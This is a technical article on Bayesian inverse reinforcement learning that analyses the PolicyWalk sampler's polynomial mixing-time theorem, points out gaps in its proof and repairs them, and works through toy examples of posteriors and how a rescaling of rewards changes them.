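# Convergence guarantees in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

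## What Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning computes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring the reward function an agent is pursuing from its observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function that someone has written down and searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. IRL is useful when nobody can write the reward down, as is usually the case with human preferences, or when the reward is itself the object of study, as for biologists who want to know what a mouse in a maze is seeking. Stuart Russell posed the problem under this name in 1998, though control theorists had studied essentially the same problem since the 1960s as inverse optimal control, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised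 the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The large size of that set causes most of the difficulty in IRL.

Bayesian IRL infers a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proposed starting with a prior over reward functions and updating it on the demonstrations to obtain the reward posterior. They sampled from this posterior by running a Markov chain. Anyone who relies on such samples assumes that the chain reaches the posterior in reasonable time and that the posterior concentrates on the true reward as demonstrations accumulate.

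### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning models the environment as a Markov decision process with N states, a set of actions, and a transition function T(s,a,s′) that gives the probability of landing in s′ after taking action a in state s. Ramachandran and Amir attach a reward R(s) to each state, so a reward function is a list of N numbers, each between −Rmax and Rmax. Many later papers let the reward depend on the action as well. A policy π assigns an action to every state. Its value Vπ(s) is the expected total reward from s onwards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

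The quantity that does most of the work is the optimal action value, the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

Q∗(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) V∗(s′), summing over next states s′,

where V∗ is the value of an optimal policy. A policy is optimal exactly when it picks, in every state, an action with the largest Q∗. In IRL the learner usually knows everything about the process except R, and has m demonstrations, each a state paired with the action the expert took there.

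Ramachandran and Amir illustrate the ambiguity with a process of four states, s0 to s3, in which the expert's best action in every state is a1. In s1, this action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each; every other action has a deterministic outcome. The expert keeps returning to s1, so the reward may be there. But a1 also leads from s1 to s2 and s3, so a high reward at either of those states fits the behaviour equally well. More data on the same policy would not resolve the ambiguity. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) also notes that a constant reward fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal.

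### The likelihood, the prior and the posterior

To weigh these candidates the learner needs a model of how rewards produce actions. The standard model is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who picks better actions more often without always picking the best:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q∗(s,a)) / Σ exp(α Q∗(s,b)), summing over all actions b.

The rationality coefficient α sets how strongly the expert favours better actions. At α = 0 the choices are random, and as α grows they approach optimal play. Learners usually treat α as known. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the expert tries to maximise reward rather than explore, and that its policy does not change over time. The probability of all m demonstrations is then the product of the m terms. Transition probabilities do not depend on the reward, so they cancel.

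The prior carries whatever the learner knows beforehand. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior over the cube of allowed rewards for a learner who knows nothing, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior where most states probably have negligible reward, and a Beta prior for planning problems in which a few goal states pay well and the rest pay little. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R), multiplying over the m demonstrations.

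A simple example has one state and two actions, left and right, both of which lead back to the same state. The reward must depend on the action, because a reward that depended only on the state would be the same for both. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 1, and suppose there are two candidate reward functions, each with prior probability one half. R₁ gives a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, and R₂ gives 0 for left and 0.5 for right. Under R₁ the best policy has a discounted return of 1/(1−0.9) = 10, so Q∗(left) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and Q∗(right) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The same steps for R₂ give Q∗(left) = 4.5 and Q∗(right) = 5.

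| Candidate | Q∗(left) | Q∗(right) | P(left) | P(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 10 | 9 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| R₂ | 4.5 | 5 | 0.378 | 0.622 |

After the expert goes left, the posterior probability of R₁ becomes 0.731/(0.731 + 0.378) = 0.66. A second left raises it to 0.79. If the third action is right, it falls back to 0.62. Because a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator can make mistakes, a single action shifts the odds but can't show with certainty which reward function is correct.

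The sum in the denominator is the same for every action but varies between rewards. Ramachandran and Amir abbreviate it to a normalising constant, 1/Z, while Choi and Kim write it out in full. Without it, a single move to the right in the toy case would favour R₁ by a factor of e⁹/e⁵, about 55, even though right is the worse action under R₁. The candidate with larger rewards would be favoured whatever the expert did. With the sum included, only differences between action values matter, so a reward that gives 3 for left and 2 for right predicts exactly the same choices as R₁.

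### Sampling, and how long it takes

A table can list two candidate reward functions, but a real problem has a continuum of them in N dimensions, and nobody can write the posterior in closed form except in a few special cases. Brute force quickly becomes impractical. With ten possible values per state, a 16-state process has 10¹⁶ reward functions, and scoring each one requires solving the decision process for Q∗. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning therefore uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples from a target distribution by running a random walk whose long-run distribution is the target.

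The usual method is the Metropolis rule. From the current reward R, the sampler proposes a nearby reward R′, using a method that is just as likely to propose R from R′ as R′ from R. It then computes the ratio of the posterior at R′ to the posterior at R. If the ratio is at least 1, the sampler moves to R′. If the ratio is below 1, it moves with probability equal to the ratio and otherwise stays at R. The posterior's normalising constant cancels in the ratio, so the sampler never has to compute it. The sums over actions inside the likelihood do not cancel, for the reason just given. PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, applies this rule on a grid of reward vectors.

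In the toy case after two lefts, a walk that always proposes the other candidate moves from R₂ to R₁ every time and from R₁ to R₂ with probability 0.21/0.79, or about 0.27. In the long run it spends 79% of its steps at R₁, which matches R₁'s posterior probability.

The distribution of the walk's position initially differs from the posterior, and total variation distance measures the difference. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, and it ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. When the toy walk starts at R₂, its distance from the posterior is 0.79, falling to 0.21 after one step, 0.056 after two, 0.015 after three and 0.004 after four. The mixing time is the number of steps until the distance falls below a stated level from the worst starting point, so here it is four steps for a level of 0.01.

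A general theorem guarantees that such a walk on a finite grid eventually converges if it can reach any reward from any other and does not cycle. The theorem does not limit how many steps this takes, which could be a thousand or more than anyone could run. A useful guarantee has to bound this number, the mixing time, typically by a polynomial in the number of states. Ramachandran and Amir offered such a bound for a uniform prior.

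### Two kinds of convergence

The algorithm can converge and still favor the wrong reward, as the toy case shows. After four steps the walk reproduces the posterior almost perfectly, with 79% on R₁. But an expert whose true reward is R₂ goes left twice in a row about one time in seven, and the posterior then favors R₁ anyway. Only further demonstrations could correct this, because running the sampler longer doesn't change the posterior.

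The chain converges to the posterior as the number of steps grows, with the demonstrations held fixed. This is a result about computation, and its proof does not use the true reward. It would hold even if the expert had chosen actions at random.

Posterior consistency is the statistical property that the posterior converges to the true reward as the number of demonstrations m grows, assuming the posterior is computed exactly. If R₁ is true in the toy case, each demonstration multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.29 on a typical run, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes around 18 demonstrations. This assumes that the expert is Boltzmann-rational with α = 1 and that the candidate rewards predict different behaviour. R₁ and the reward with values 3 and 2 predict the same behaviour, so no amount of data can separate them, and the posterior can at most concentrate on the pair. Bajgar and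 colleagues (2026) give two reasons for wanting a posterior rather than a single estimate: several rewards can explain the behaviour equally well even in the limit of many demonstrations, and real data sets are finite.

### Acting on the posterior

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) distinguish two purposes for the posterior in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In reward learning, the aim is to learn the reward itself, as in research on drivers' preferences. In apprenticeship learning, the aim is to find a policy that performs well under a reward the learner never sees. Once the learner knows which action is better in some state, finding out exactly how much better it is helps reward learning but may not help apprenticeship learning.

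For apprenticeship learning, Ramachandran and Amir define the policy loss as ‖V∗(R) − Vπ(R)‖, the norm over all states of the gap between the best achievable values and the values the policy achieves. They state a theorem that, for every p-norm, the policy with the smallest expected loss under the posterior is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. If that is right, the learner only needs to average the sampled rewards and solve one ordinary decision process with that average as its reward.

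The proof starts from the fact that, for a fixed policy, value is linear in reward: Vπ(R) = (I − γTπ)⁻¹R, where Tπ is the policy's transition matrix. A policy's expected value therefore equals its value under the mean reward, so the policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the highest expected value in every state. The argument is sound up to this point. The next step goes from the fact that V∗(R) is never below Vπ(R) to the conclusion that this policy also minimizes the expected norm of V∗(R) − Vπ(R).

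The conclusion follows for the 1-norm, which sums the differences over states. The differences are never negative, so their sum is the total of V∗ minus the total of Vπ. The total of V∗ does not depend on the policy, and the mean-optimal policy maximises the expected total of Vπ. The same argument works for any fixed weighting of the states. The step fails for other norms because the expected norm depends on the joint distribution of the losses, not only on the average of each.

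A small counterexample has two starting states, x and y, with three actions each. Every action leads to an absorbing state, where no decisions remain. The posterior gives probability one half to each of two rewards, A and B. The entries are the discounted values of the actions.

| Action | Value under A | Value under B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, bold | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| x, cautious | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
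| x, contrary | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| y, bold | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| y, cautious | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| y, contrary | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The best available value is 3 in every case. Bold is the unique optimum for the mean reward in both states, and its regrets (the shortfalls from the best value) at x and y are (2, 0) under A and (0, 2) under B. Playing cautious in both states gives regrets of (1.1, 1.1) under both A and B. Summed over states, bold loses 2 and cautious loses 2.2, which agrees with the theorem. But bold loses more than cautious under the Euclidean norm (2 against about 1.56) and on the worst state alone (2 against 1.1). With these numbers, the ranking under the p-norm flips at a p of about 1.16. For any p above 1, lowering the cautious regret close enough to 1 makes the theorem fail.

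This does less damage than one might fear. Ramachandran and Amir measured policy loss in their experiments with the 1-norm, where the theorem holds, and later authors have tended to restate the result in its correct form. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) prove it only for expected return, without norms. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) use regret averaged over the starting states, which is a weighted sum, so the result holds.

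Choi and Kim raise a different worry about the posterior mean reward. In their five-state chain, the demonstrations contain the optimal action for every state, yet the optimal policy for the mean reward picks another action in one state, or in two under a uniform prior. They prefer the single most probable reward, whose optimal policy matches the expert's in this example. This does not contradict the theorem. Because the expert is fallible, a demonstration is only evidence of which action is best. A posterior that is still broad can put enough weight on rewards under which the expert erred that a different action has the higher expected value. Whether to choose that action over the expert's depends on how much one trusts the prior and α.

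The larger limitation is the choice of expected return as the goal. Bajgar and colleagues (2025) argue that this goal may not be enough in safety-critical settings, and ask instead for a policy whose expected return is within ε of the optimum with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. A learner cannot check this condition from the mean reward. It needs the spread of the posterior, including the improbable rewards under which the policy would do badly, and a chain that has not yet mixed may have missed those rewards.

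## The PolicyWalk sampler and the proof that it mixes in polynomial time

PolicyWalk is a Metropolis sampler that keeps track of the optimal policy for its current reward, so most steps don't require solving the decision process from scratch. Ramachandran and Amir built it on an older grid walk and derived their polynomial-time guarantee from an existing bound on that walk's mixing time.

### One step of the walk

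The sampler allows only reward vectors whose entries are multiples of a fixed step size δ. These vectors form a grid in N dimensions. Each grid point has 2N neighbours, which differ from it by δ in the reward of a single state. The run begins at a random grid point R, where policy iteration finds an optimal policy π. Policy iteration computes the values of a policy, switches each state to the action that looks best under those values, and repeats until nothing changes. The sampler then loops through four operations:

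1. Pick one of the 2N neighbours, R̃, uniformly at random.
2. Compute Qπ(s,a) under R̃ for every state and action. This is the value of taking a in s and following π afterwards.
3. Check whether any action has a higher Qπ than the action π prescribes. If none does, π is still optimal and Qπ equals Q∗. Otherwise run policy iteration on R̃, starting from π, to obtain a new policy and its action values.
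4. Move to R̃ or stay at R by the Metropolis rule. After a move, adopt the new policy if there is one.

Under a uniform prior, rewards outside the allowed cube have posterior probability zero, so the walk never leaves the cube.

In the one-state example with γ = 0.9, α = 1, δ = 0.25 and two observed moves to the left, suppose the walk is at a reward of 0.5 for each action, with "left" as its policy, and proposes raising the reward for right to 0.75. Under the old policy, Q(left) is 5 and Q(right) is 0.75 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.25, so "left" is no longer optimal. Policy iteration switches to "right", which makes Q(left) 7.25 and Q(right) 7.5. The probability of a left move drops from 0.5 to 0.438, and the walk accepts the proposal with probability (0.438/0.5)², or about 0.77.

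The saving comes from the second operation. Since Vπ(R) = (I − γTπ)⁻¹R, changing one state's reward by δ adds δ times one column of that inverse matrix to the values. A program that stores the inverse, and its product with each action's transition matrix, can update every action value with about one addition each. With k actions, the costs up to constant factors are:

| Operation | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
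| Propose a neighbour | 1 |
| Update Qπ for all states and actions | Nk |
| Test whether π is still optimal | Nk |
| Compute the posterior ratio, with demonstrations tallied by state and action | Nk |
| One round of policy iteration | N³ + kN² |
| Rebuild the stored matrices for a new policy | kN³, or kN² if only one state's action changed |

For 1,000 states and four actions, a step that keeps its policy needs a few thousand operations for each of these tasks, while solving for the values from scratch takes about a billion. Ramachandran and Amir expect a new policy to differ only slightly from the old one, so that a few rounds of policy iteration suffice, but they do not say how often the policy changes. For a fixed discount factor, policy iteration needs polynomially many rounds even in the worst case. Each step therefore takes polynomial time, and the polynomial-time guarantee depends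 on how many steps the sampler needs.

In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) describe a trade-off in choosing the step size for Metropolis samplers in general. The walk often rejects large jumps, while small jumps produce tightly correlated samples. They also object to the amount of computation that planning inside the loop requires, and their own sampler, which proposes action values instead of rewards, scales better. PolicyWalk is still in use, though not always with the grid. Bajgar and colleagues ran it in 2025 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the posterior to move all the rewards at once. They took 100 warm-up steps and then between 200 and 1,000 more, depending on the environment. The 2007 theorem covers only the version that moves one reward at a time on a grid.

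### A lemma for nearly log-concave densities

The bound on the number of steps comes from Applegate and Kannan (1991), in *Sampling and Integration of Near Log-Concave functions*. Let F be a positive function on the cube where each of n coordinates lies between −d and d, and let f = log F. The lemma has two conditions, which must hold for all points x and y in the cube and every λ between 0 and 1:

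|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × maxᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

f(λx + (1−λ)y) ≥ λf(x) + (1−λ)f(y) − b

L is a Lipschitz constant that limits how steeply the log-density f can change. If b is zero, the second condition means that f is concave, so the density F is log-concave and has no separate peaks. If b, the deficit, is positive, f can fall up to b below the straight line between two of its values. The density can then fall between two equally high peaks to e⁻ᵇ of their height, which is 37% for b = 1 and 0.005% for b = 10.

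As Ramachandran and Amir state the lemma, the grid walk comes within ε of F in

O(n² d² L² e²ᵇ log(1/ε)) steps.

### Conductance

The idea behind the lemma is that a random walk mixes slowly only if it has a bottleneck. Suppose the walk has reached its long-run distribution and is in a set A of grid points. It then has some probability of leaving A on the next step. The conductance φ is the smallest such probability over all sets A that hold at most half of the total probability.

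Vempala (2005), in *Geometric Random Walks*, the survey that Ramachandran and Amir cite for their grid walk, explains how conductance controls mixing. Escaping from the worst set takes about 1/φ steps on average, so mixing cannot be much faster than that. In the other direction, the total variation distance after t steps is at most

√M × (1 − φ²/2)ᵗ,

where M is the largest factor by which the starting distribution exceeds the target on any event. This makes about 2/φ² steps enough to shrink the distance by a constant factor. The bound applies to a lazy walk, which stays put half the time and so cannot cycle. PolicyWalk as published is not lazy, but making it so would only double the running time.

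A flat posterior over 16 states, with ten grid values for each state's reward, shows how loose the two limits can be. The worst cut divides the cube in half across one coordinate. A walk in the lower half can leave only from the layer next to the cut, which holds a fifth of that half. From there it must pick the right coordinate and direction, which has probability 1/32. The conductance is therefore 1/160, and the two limits are 160 steps and 51,200 steps. The exact rate can be calculated here because the coordinates are independent under the flat posterior. The slowest-decaying deviation from that posterior shrinks by a factor of e every 327 steps, which is much closer to the lower limit.

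To bound the conductance of a general density, one has to show that every set A has a large boundary. A convex region cannot be shaped like a dumbbell, where a thin corridor forms a tiny boundary between two big chambers. Vempala states that if two parts of a convex region of diameter D lie a distance t apart, the space between them has at least 2t/D times the volume of the smaller part. The same inequality holds under any log-concave density, with probability in place of volume.

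On a grid with spacing δ, an inequality of this kind implies that roughly a fraction δ/d of any set lies next to its boundary. The walk must also pick a useful coordinate, which lowers φ by a factor of n, to order δ/(nd). *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014) restates Applegate and Kannan's conductance bound for a cube, which in the notation used here is δ/(8nd), apart from a factor close to 1 on a fine grid. The number of steps grows as 1/φ², or n²d²/δ², which becomes the lemma's n²d²L² when δ = 1/L.

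When f stays within b/2 of some concave function, the factor e²ᵇ follows from a bound on the conductance φ. Replacing F by the corresponding log-concave density changes the flow across any cut, and the weight of any set, by a factor of at most e^(b/2). The conductance is therefore lower than in the log-concave case by a factor of at most eᵇ, and 1/φ² is higher by a factor of at most e²ᵇ.

In *Escaping the Local Minima via Simulated Annealing* (2015), Belloni, Liang and colleagues proved a similar result for hit-and-run, a walk that picks a random line through the current point and can jump anywhere along it. Their bound contains e⁶ᵇ, so it still grows exponentially with b despite the long jumps. They also point out that in high dimensions a function with deficit b can lie further than b/2 from every concave function, by a factor that grows with log n. The short explanation therefore doesn't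 fully prove the lemma, but it does cover the function in the 2007 theorem.

### Grid spacing and starting point

The formula in the 2007 paper doesn't include the grid spacing δ, although PolicyWalk takes δ as an input, so the lemma makes sense only for a particular choice of grid. In the flat example, halving the spacing gives each reward 20 possible values and raises the number of steps from 327 to about 1,300. The formula would also give zero steps for a flat density, which has L = 0.

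Frieze and Kannan (1999), in *Log-Sobolev Inequalities and Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions*, make that choice explicit. They study the same one-coordinate Metropolis walk for exactly log-concave densities and improve on the bounds in Frieze, Kannan and Polson (1994), *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions*. In their theorem the number of steps grows as nD²/δ², where D is the diameter of the region. A cube of half-width d has diameter 2d√n, which gives 4n²d²/δ². They suggest a spacing δ of order 1/L, which gives the same n²d²L² growth as the lemma. Their theorem also has an error term for grid cells that stick out of the region, but this term disappears when the cells tile a cube exactly.

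The bound grows as 1/δ² as the grid spacing δ shrinks. The ε in the lemma's log(1/ε) term is the distance to the posterior on the grid, which only approximates the continuous posterior. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* requires the sampled density to match the continuous one everywhere to within a factor of e^(±ε). That takes a spacing proportional to ε, so the number of steps grows at least as fast as 1/ε². Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2021), in *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions with Infinity-Distance Guarantees*, attribute this growth to the grid and avoid it by running a chain on the continuous region, where the step size does not depend on ε. Frieze and Kannan suggest keeping the coarser grid and using rejection sampling inside the chosen cell.

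The formula also omits the effect of the starting point. By the conductance bound, the walk needs about (2/φ²) × (½ log M + log(1/ε)) steps. When a walk starts from a single point of a flat grid, M equals the number of grid points, which is 10¹⁶ in the 16-state example. Then ½ log M is 18.4, while log(1/ε) is only 4.6 for ε = 0.01, so the start accounts for most of the bound. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* includes a similar term, which multiplies the number of steps by roughly n for a bad start. Frieze and Kannan reduce the dependence on M to log log M, which is about 3.6 here. According to *Zeroth-order Logconcave Sampling* (2025), the bound for the first grid walk on convex bodies was polynomial in M/ε, a much heavier dependence.

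The omission is harmless for PolicyWalk if the random starting vector is uniform over the cube, because M is then at most e raised to the range of f, and the theorem's hypotheses keep that range below a constant. The missing term would matter again if the walk started from a corner of the cube or from someone's best guess at the reward.

### The theorem and its proof

Ramachandran and Amir's theorem states that, with a uniform prior over the cube of allowed rewards and Rmax = O(1/N), PolicyWalk samples the posterior to within ε in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps. They prove it by checking the lemma's two conditions.

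**The log-density.** The prior is constant on the cube, so it drops out. Ramachandran and Amir also drop the likelihood's normalising constant, even though it varies with the reward, and work with

f(R) = α Σ Q∗(sᵢ, aᵢ, R), summing over the demonstrations.

For any fixed policy, Qπ is linear in R, and Q∗ is the maximum of these linear functions over all policies. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so f is convex, but the lemma requires it to be nearly concave. The proof therefore has to show that f falls only slightly short of concavity.

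For any policy π, the function fπ(R) = α Σ Qπ(sᵢ, aᵢ, R) is linear in R. It is also a lower bound on f, because no policy does better than the optimal one.

**The deficit.** No action value can exceed Rmax(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Rmax/(1−γ) in size. With m demonstrations, f is at most αmRmax/(1−γ) and fπ is at least minus that amount. Hence fπ ≥ f − b everywhere, with b = 2αmRmax/(1−γ). The paper has N where m stands here, which amounts to assuming one demonstration per state. For any two rewards R₁ and R₂,

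f(λR₁ + (1−λ)R₂) ≥ fπ(λR₁ + (1−λ)R₂)
= λfπ(R₁) + (1−λ)fπ(R₂)
≥ λf(R₁) + (1−λ)f(R₂) − b.

This is the lemma's second condition. It also means f is within b/2 of the linear function fπ + b/2, so the short explanation of e²ᵇ applies.

Suppose a demonstrated action leads to a junction where the expert can enter either of two absorbing states, with rewards r₁ and r₂. With γ = 0.9, Q∗ contains the term γ² max(r₁, r₂)/(1−γ) = 8.1 × max(r₁, r₂). This term is 8.1 at the rewards (1, −1) and (−1, 1) but 0 at their midpoint, so f sags by 8.1α there. With Rmax = 1, the proof allows a sag of 20α for one demonstration, so its crude bound is only about two and a half times the sag in this example.

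The published argument for the Lipschitz constant fails. Ramachandran and Amir divide the largest difference between values of f in the cube by the cube's width, O(1/N). But a Lipschitz constant has to hold for every pair of rewards, including very close pairs, and a function with a small total range can still be very steep in places.

The correct argument is short. Let Δ be the largest difference between R₁ and R₂ in any one state. Under a fixed policy, the two rewards differ by at most Δ at each time step, so the action values differ by at most Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Δ/(1−γ). Now let π₁ be optimal for R₁. Then

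Q∗(s,a,R₁) = Qπ₁(s,a,R₁) ≤ Qπ₁(s,a,R₂) + Δ/(1−γ) ≤ Q∗(s,a,R₂) + Δ/(1−γ).

Exchanging R₁ and R₂ gives the same inequality in the other direction, so Q∗ changes by at most Δ/(1−γ). No smaller constant works, since adding Δ to the reward of every state raises every action value by exactly Δ/(1−γ). Summing over the demonstrations gives L = αm/(1−γ). Restoring the normalising constant would at most double L. With one demonstration per state, L is O(N), the same order as in the paper, so the error does not change the theorem.

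**Substitution.** With n = N, d = O(1/N), L = O(N) and b = O(1), the lemma gives

O(N² × 1/N² × N² × e^(O(1)) × log(1/ε)) = O(N² log(1/ε)).

The factors d and L cancel. On a grid of spacing 1/L, each reward takes about 2dL values, and this number does not grow with N. With Rmax = 1/N, α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the number is 20. The N² comes entirely from moving one coordinate at a time, and it is pessimistic for a flat posterior, where the true order is N log N. Multiplying the number of steps by the operations per step gives about kN³ log(1/ε) operations, plus the replanning. Ramachandran and Amir add that Rmax = O(1/N) is hardly a restriction because the rewards can be rescaled afterwards, but rescaling them without adjusting α changes the posterior.

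### The experiments

Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two kinds of expert. One learned its policy by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and they stopped its training just short of the optimal policy. The other maximised expected reward over only the next k steps, where k was slightly less than the length of the task. Neither expert was Boltzmann-rational, so the sampler's model of both was approximate.

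Ramachandran and Amir ran PolicyWalk with a uniform prior and compared it with Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm, which returns a single reward function. For both experts, PolicyWalk's estimates were substantially closer to the true reward and its policy loss was substantially lower. This is evidence that averaging over a posterior helps, but it is weak evidence about mixing, because a chain that had covered only part of the posterior might still beat a single estimate. In a further test on simulated adventure games, a prior that links the rewards of similar states did better than uniform and Gaussian priors, but the theorem does not cover that prior.

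The paper gives no step counts, step sizes or acceptance rates for these runs, and it doesn't compare chains from different starting points. The step counts matter for the larger problems because, even with a flat posterior and ten values per reward, a 1,000-state problem needs about 20,000 steps to shrink the slowest-decaying deviation from the posterior by a factor of e. A plot of the steps needed against N would have tested the N² prediction directly.

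The most direct check of the posterior used a process with 16 states. Ramachandran and Amir generated many reward functions, kept those under which the expert produced the observed trajectory, and treated these as samples from the true distribution. They then plotted the rewards of two arbitrarily chosen states, once for these samples and once for PolicyWalk's, and judged the two sets of points very close. A chain badly stuck in either of those two rewards would probably have failed this test. But the plots leave out the other 14 rewards, so a chain confined to one of two regions that differ only in those rewards would have produced the same plots.

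## What the polynomial-time theorem assumes

Ramachandran and Amir's bound of O(N² log(1/ε)) steps mentions only the number of states and the accuracy. The discount factor, the number of demonstrations and the expert's rationality can slow the walk too, but the O hides them. A single quantity collects them:

κ = α m Rmax/(1−γ)

No action value exceeds Rmax/(1−γ) in absolute value, so the log-density f in the published proof always lies between −κ and κ. The demonstrations barely distinguish between rewards when κ is small, but can favour one over another by an enormous factor when κ is large.

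### The bound in terms of κ

The lemma behind the theorem gives N²d²L²e²ᵇ log(1/ε) steps, up to a constant. In the proof, d = Rmax, L = αm/(1−γ) and b = 2αmRmax/(1−γ), so dL = κ and b = 2κ. The bound is therefore

N² κ² e^(4κ) log(1/ε)

This bound is polynomial in N only while κ stays below some fixed limit. The published proof keeps κ below that limit by combining Rmax = O(1/N) with one demonstration per state, so that the N in m cancels the 1/N in Rmax. If m can vary, the bound grows exponentially with m, so the guarantee gets worse as the learner receives more of the data it needs to identify the reward. With 100 states, Rmax = 0.01, α = 1 and γ = 0.9, each further demonstration adds 0.1 to κ and multiplies the bound by about 1.5.

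Data sets larger than the state space are common. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) tested their method on grid worlds of 81 cells and gave the learner up to nine demonstrated trajectories of 100 steps each.

Even at m = N, the hidden constant is huge. With α = 1, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1/N, κ is 10 and e^(4κ) is about 2.4 × 10¹⁷. For 16 states and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2.8 × 10²² steps if the lemma's own unstated constant is 1, which would take almost 900 million years at a million steps per second. Scoring every point on the grid would take fewer evaluations, since 20 values for each of the 16 rewards give only 6.6 × 10²⁰ points. Raising γ to 0.99 makes κ 100 and e^(4κ) about 10¹⁷⁴.

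Some of this comes from a loose bound on the deficit b, the most that f can fall below a straight line between two of its values. At the midpoint between two rewards in the cube, no entry is more than Rmax away from its value at either end. Since f changes by at most L times the largest change in any entry, it can fall below the line by at most L × Rmax = κ there, and by no more than that at other points. So b can be κ instead of 2κ, and the lemma then gives e^(2κ), which is 4.9 × 10⁸ for κ = 10. This improvement relies on the lemma exactly as Ramachandran and Amir state it. The simpler conductance argument, which compares f with a nearby concave function, gives only e^(4κ).

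Belloni and colleagues' bound for hit-and-run fares no better: with b = 2κ, its factor of e⁶ᵇ becomes e^(12κ).

### The missing normaliser

The published proof omits the likelihood's normalising sum, so the theorem, taken literally, is about the density exp(f), where f is α times a sum of Q∗ values. Raising any state's reward can never lower a Q∗ value, so exp(f) is largest at the corner of the cube where every state has reward Rmax, whatever the expert demonstrated. At that corner all actions are equally good, and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would choose among them at random.

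The proof can be repaired. The true log-likelihood is

g(R) = f(R) − Σ log Σ exp(α Q∗(sᵢ, b, R)),

where the inner sum runs over all actions b and the outer sum over the m demonstrations. The first part, f, varies by at most 2κ over the cube. So does the second part, because shifting every action value by some amount shifts the logarithm by α times that amount. Together they vary by at most 4κ. A function with a total range of 4κ cannot sag by more than 4κ, so the lemma applies with b = 4κ. The Lipschitz constant at most doubles, and the bound becomes

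4 N² κ² e^(8κ) log(1/ε)

For fixed κ this is O(N² log(1/ε)), so the theorem still holds. But with κ = 10 the exponential factor rises from e⁴⁰ to e⁸⁰, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴.

This loss is avoidable because each Q∗ is a convex function of the reward, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of convex functions is also convex. The likelihood subtracts this logarithm, which adds a concave function to f. Adding a concave function cannot increase the deficit, so the deficit stays at the value it had without the normaliser. With the published deficit of 2κ, the exponential factor is still e^(4κ). With the tighter deficit of κ, the corrected bound is 4N²κ²e^(2κ) log(1/ε). Leaving out the normaliser was a serious gap in the argument, but filling it adds only a factor of 4.

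### Rescaling the rewards

Ramachandran and Amir justify the condition Rmax = O(1/N) by rescaling the rewards afterwards. Rescaling preserves the optimal policy for any single reward function, but not the posterior.

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every Q∗ by c. The choice probabilities depend only on α Q∗, so the reward cR with coefficient α predicts the same behaviour as R with coefficient cα. Suppose a learner believes that rewards lie between −1 and 1, and has 100 states, 100 demonstrations, α = 1 and γ = 0.9. Then κ is 1,000. Shrinking the range of rewards to ±0.01 reduces κ to 10. But if the learner leaves α at 1 and multiplies the samples by 100, the rescaled samples follow the posterior for α = 0.01 on the original range. To get the intended posterior, the learner must raise α to 100 on the smaller range, which brings κ back to 1,000.

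This can also change the apprentice's policy. In the one-state example from the beginning, R₁ assigns a reward of 1 to left and 0 to right, and R₂ assigns 0 to left and 0.5 to right. Suppose the expert goes right three times.

| | α = 1 | Rewards shrunk 100-fold, α still 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability of R₁ | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Mean reward for left, after scaling back | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Mean reward for right, after scaling back | 0.46 | 0.25 |
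| Apprentice's choice | right | left |

In the shrunken model, the expert acts almost at random, so three moves to the right hardly shift the prior. The prior mean favours left, so the apprentice goes left.

In large problems, the condition makes every expert look as if they choose almost at random. With 1,000 states, Rmax = 0.001, α = 1 and γ = 0.9, no two actions in a state can differ in value by more than 0.018. A Boltzmann-rational expert choosing between two actions then picks the better one at most 50.5% of the time.

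Other authors avoid the confusion by fixing the scale of the reward. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) use a prior under which the rewards are positive and sum to 1. They see this as an advantage because it clearly separates the reward function from the rationality coefficient. Brown and Niekum make the absolute values of their reward weights sum to 1, because otherwise rescaling the weights could make the policy loss any size. Papers that treat α as known, which Bajgar and colleagues (2025) describe as usual, also need such a convention, because a value of α has no meaning until the units of reward are fixed. Changing the units and α together leaves κ unchanged, so a different choice of units cannot make the theorem apply to a problem it doesn't already cover.

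### Drawing rewards from the prior

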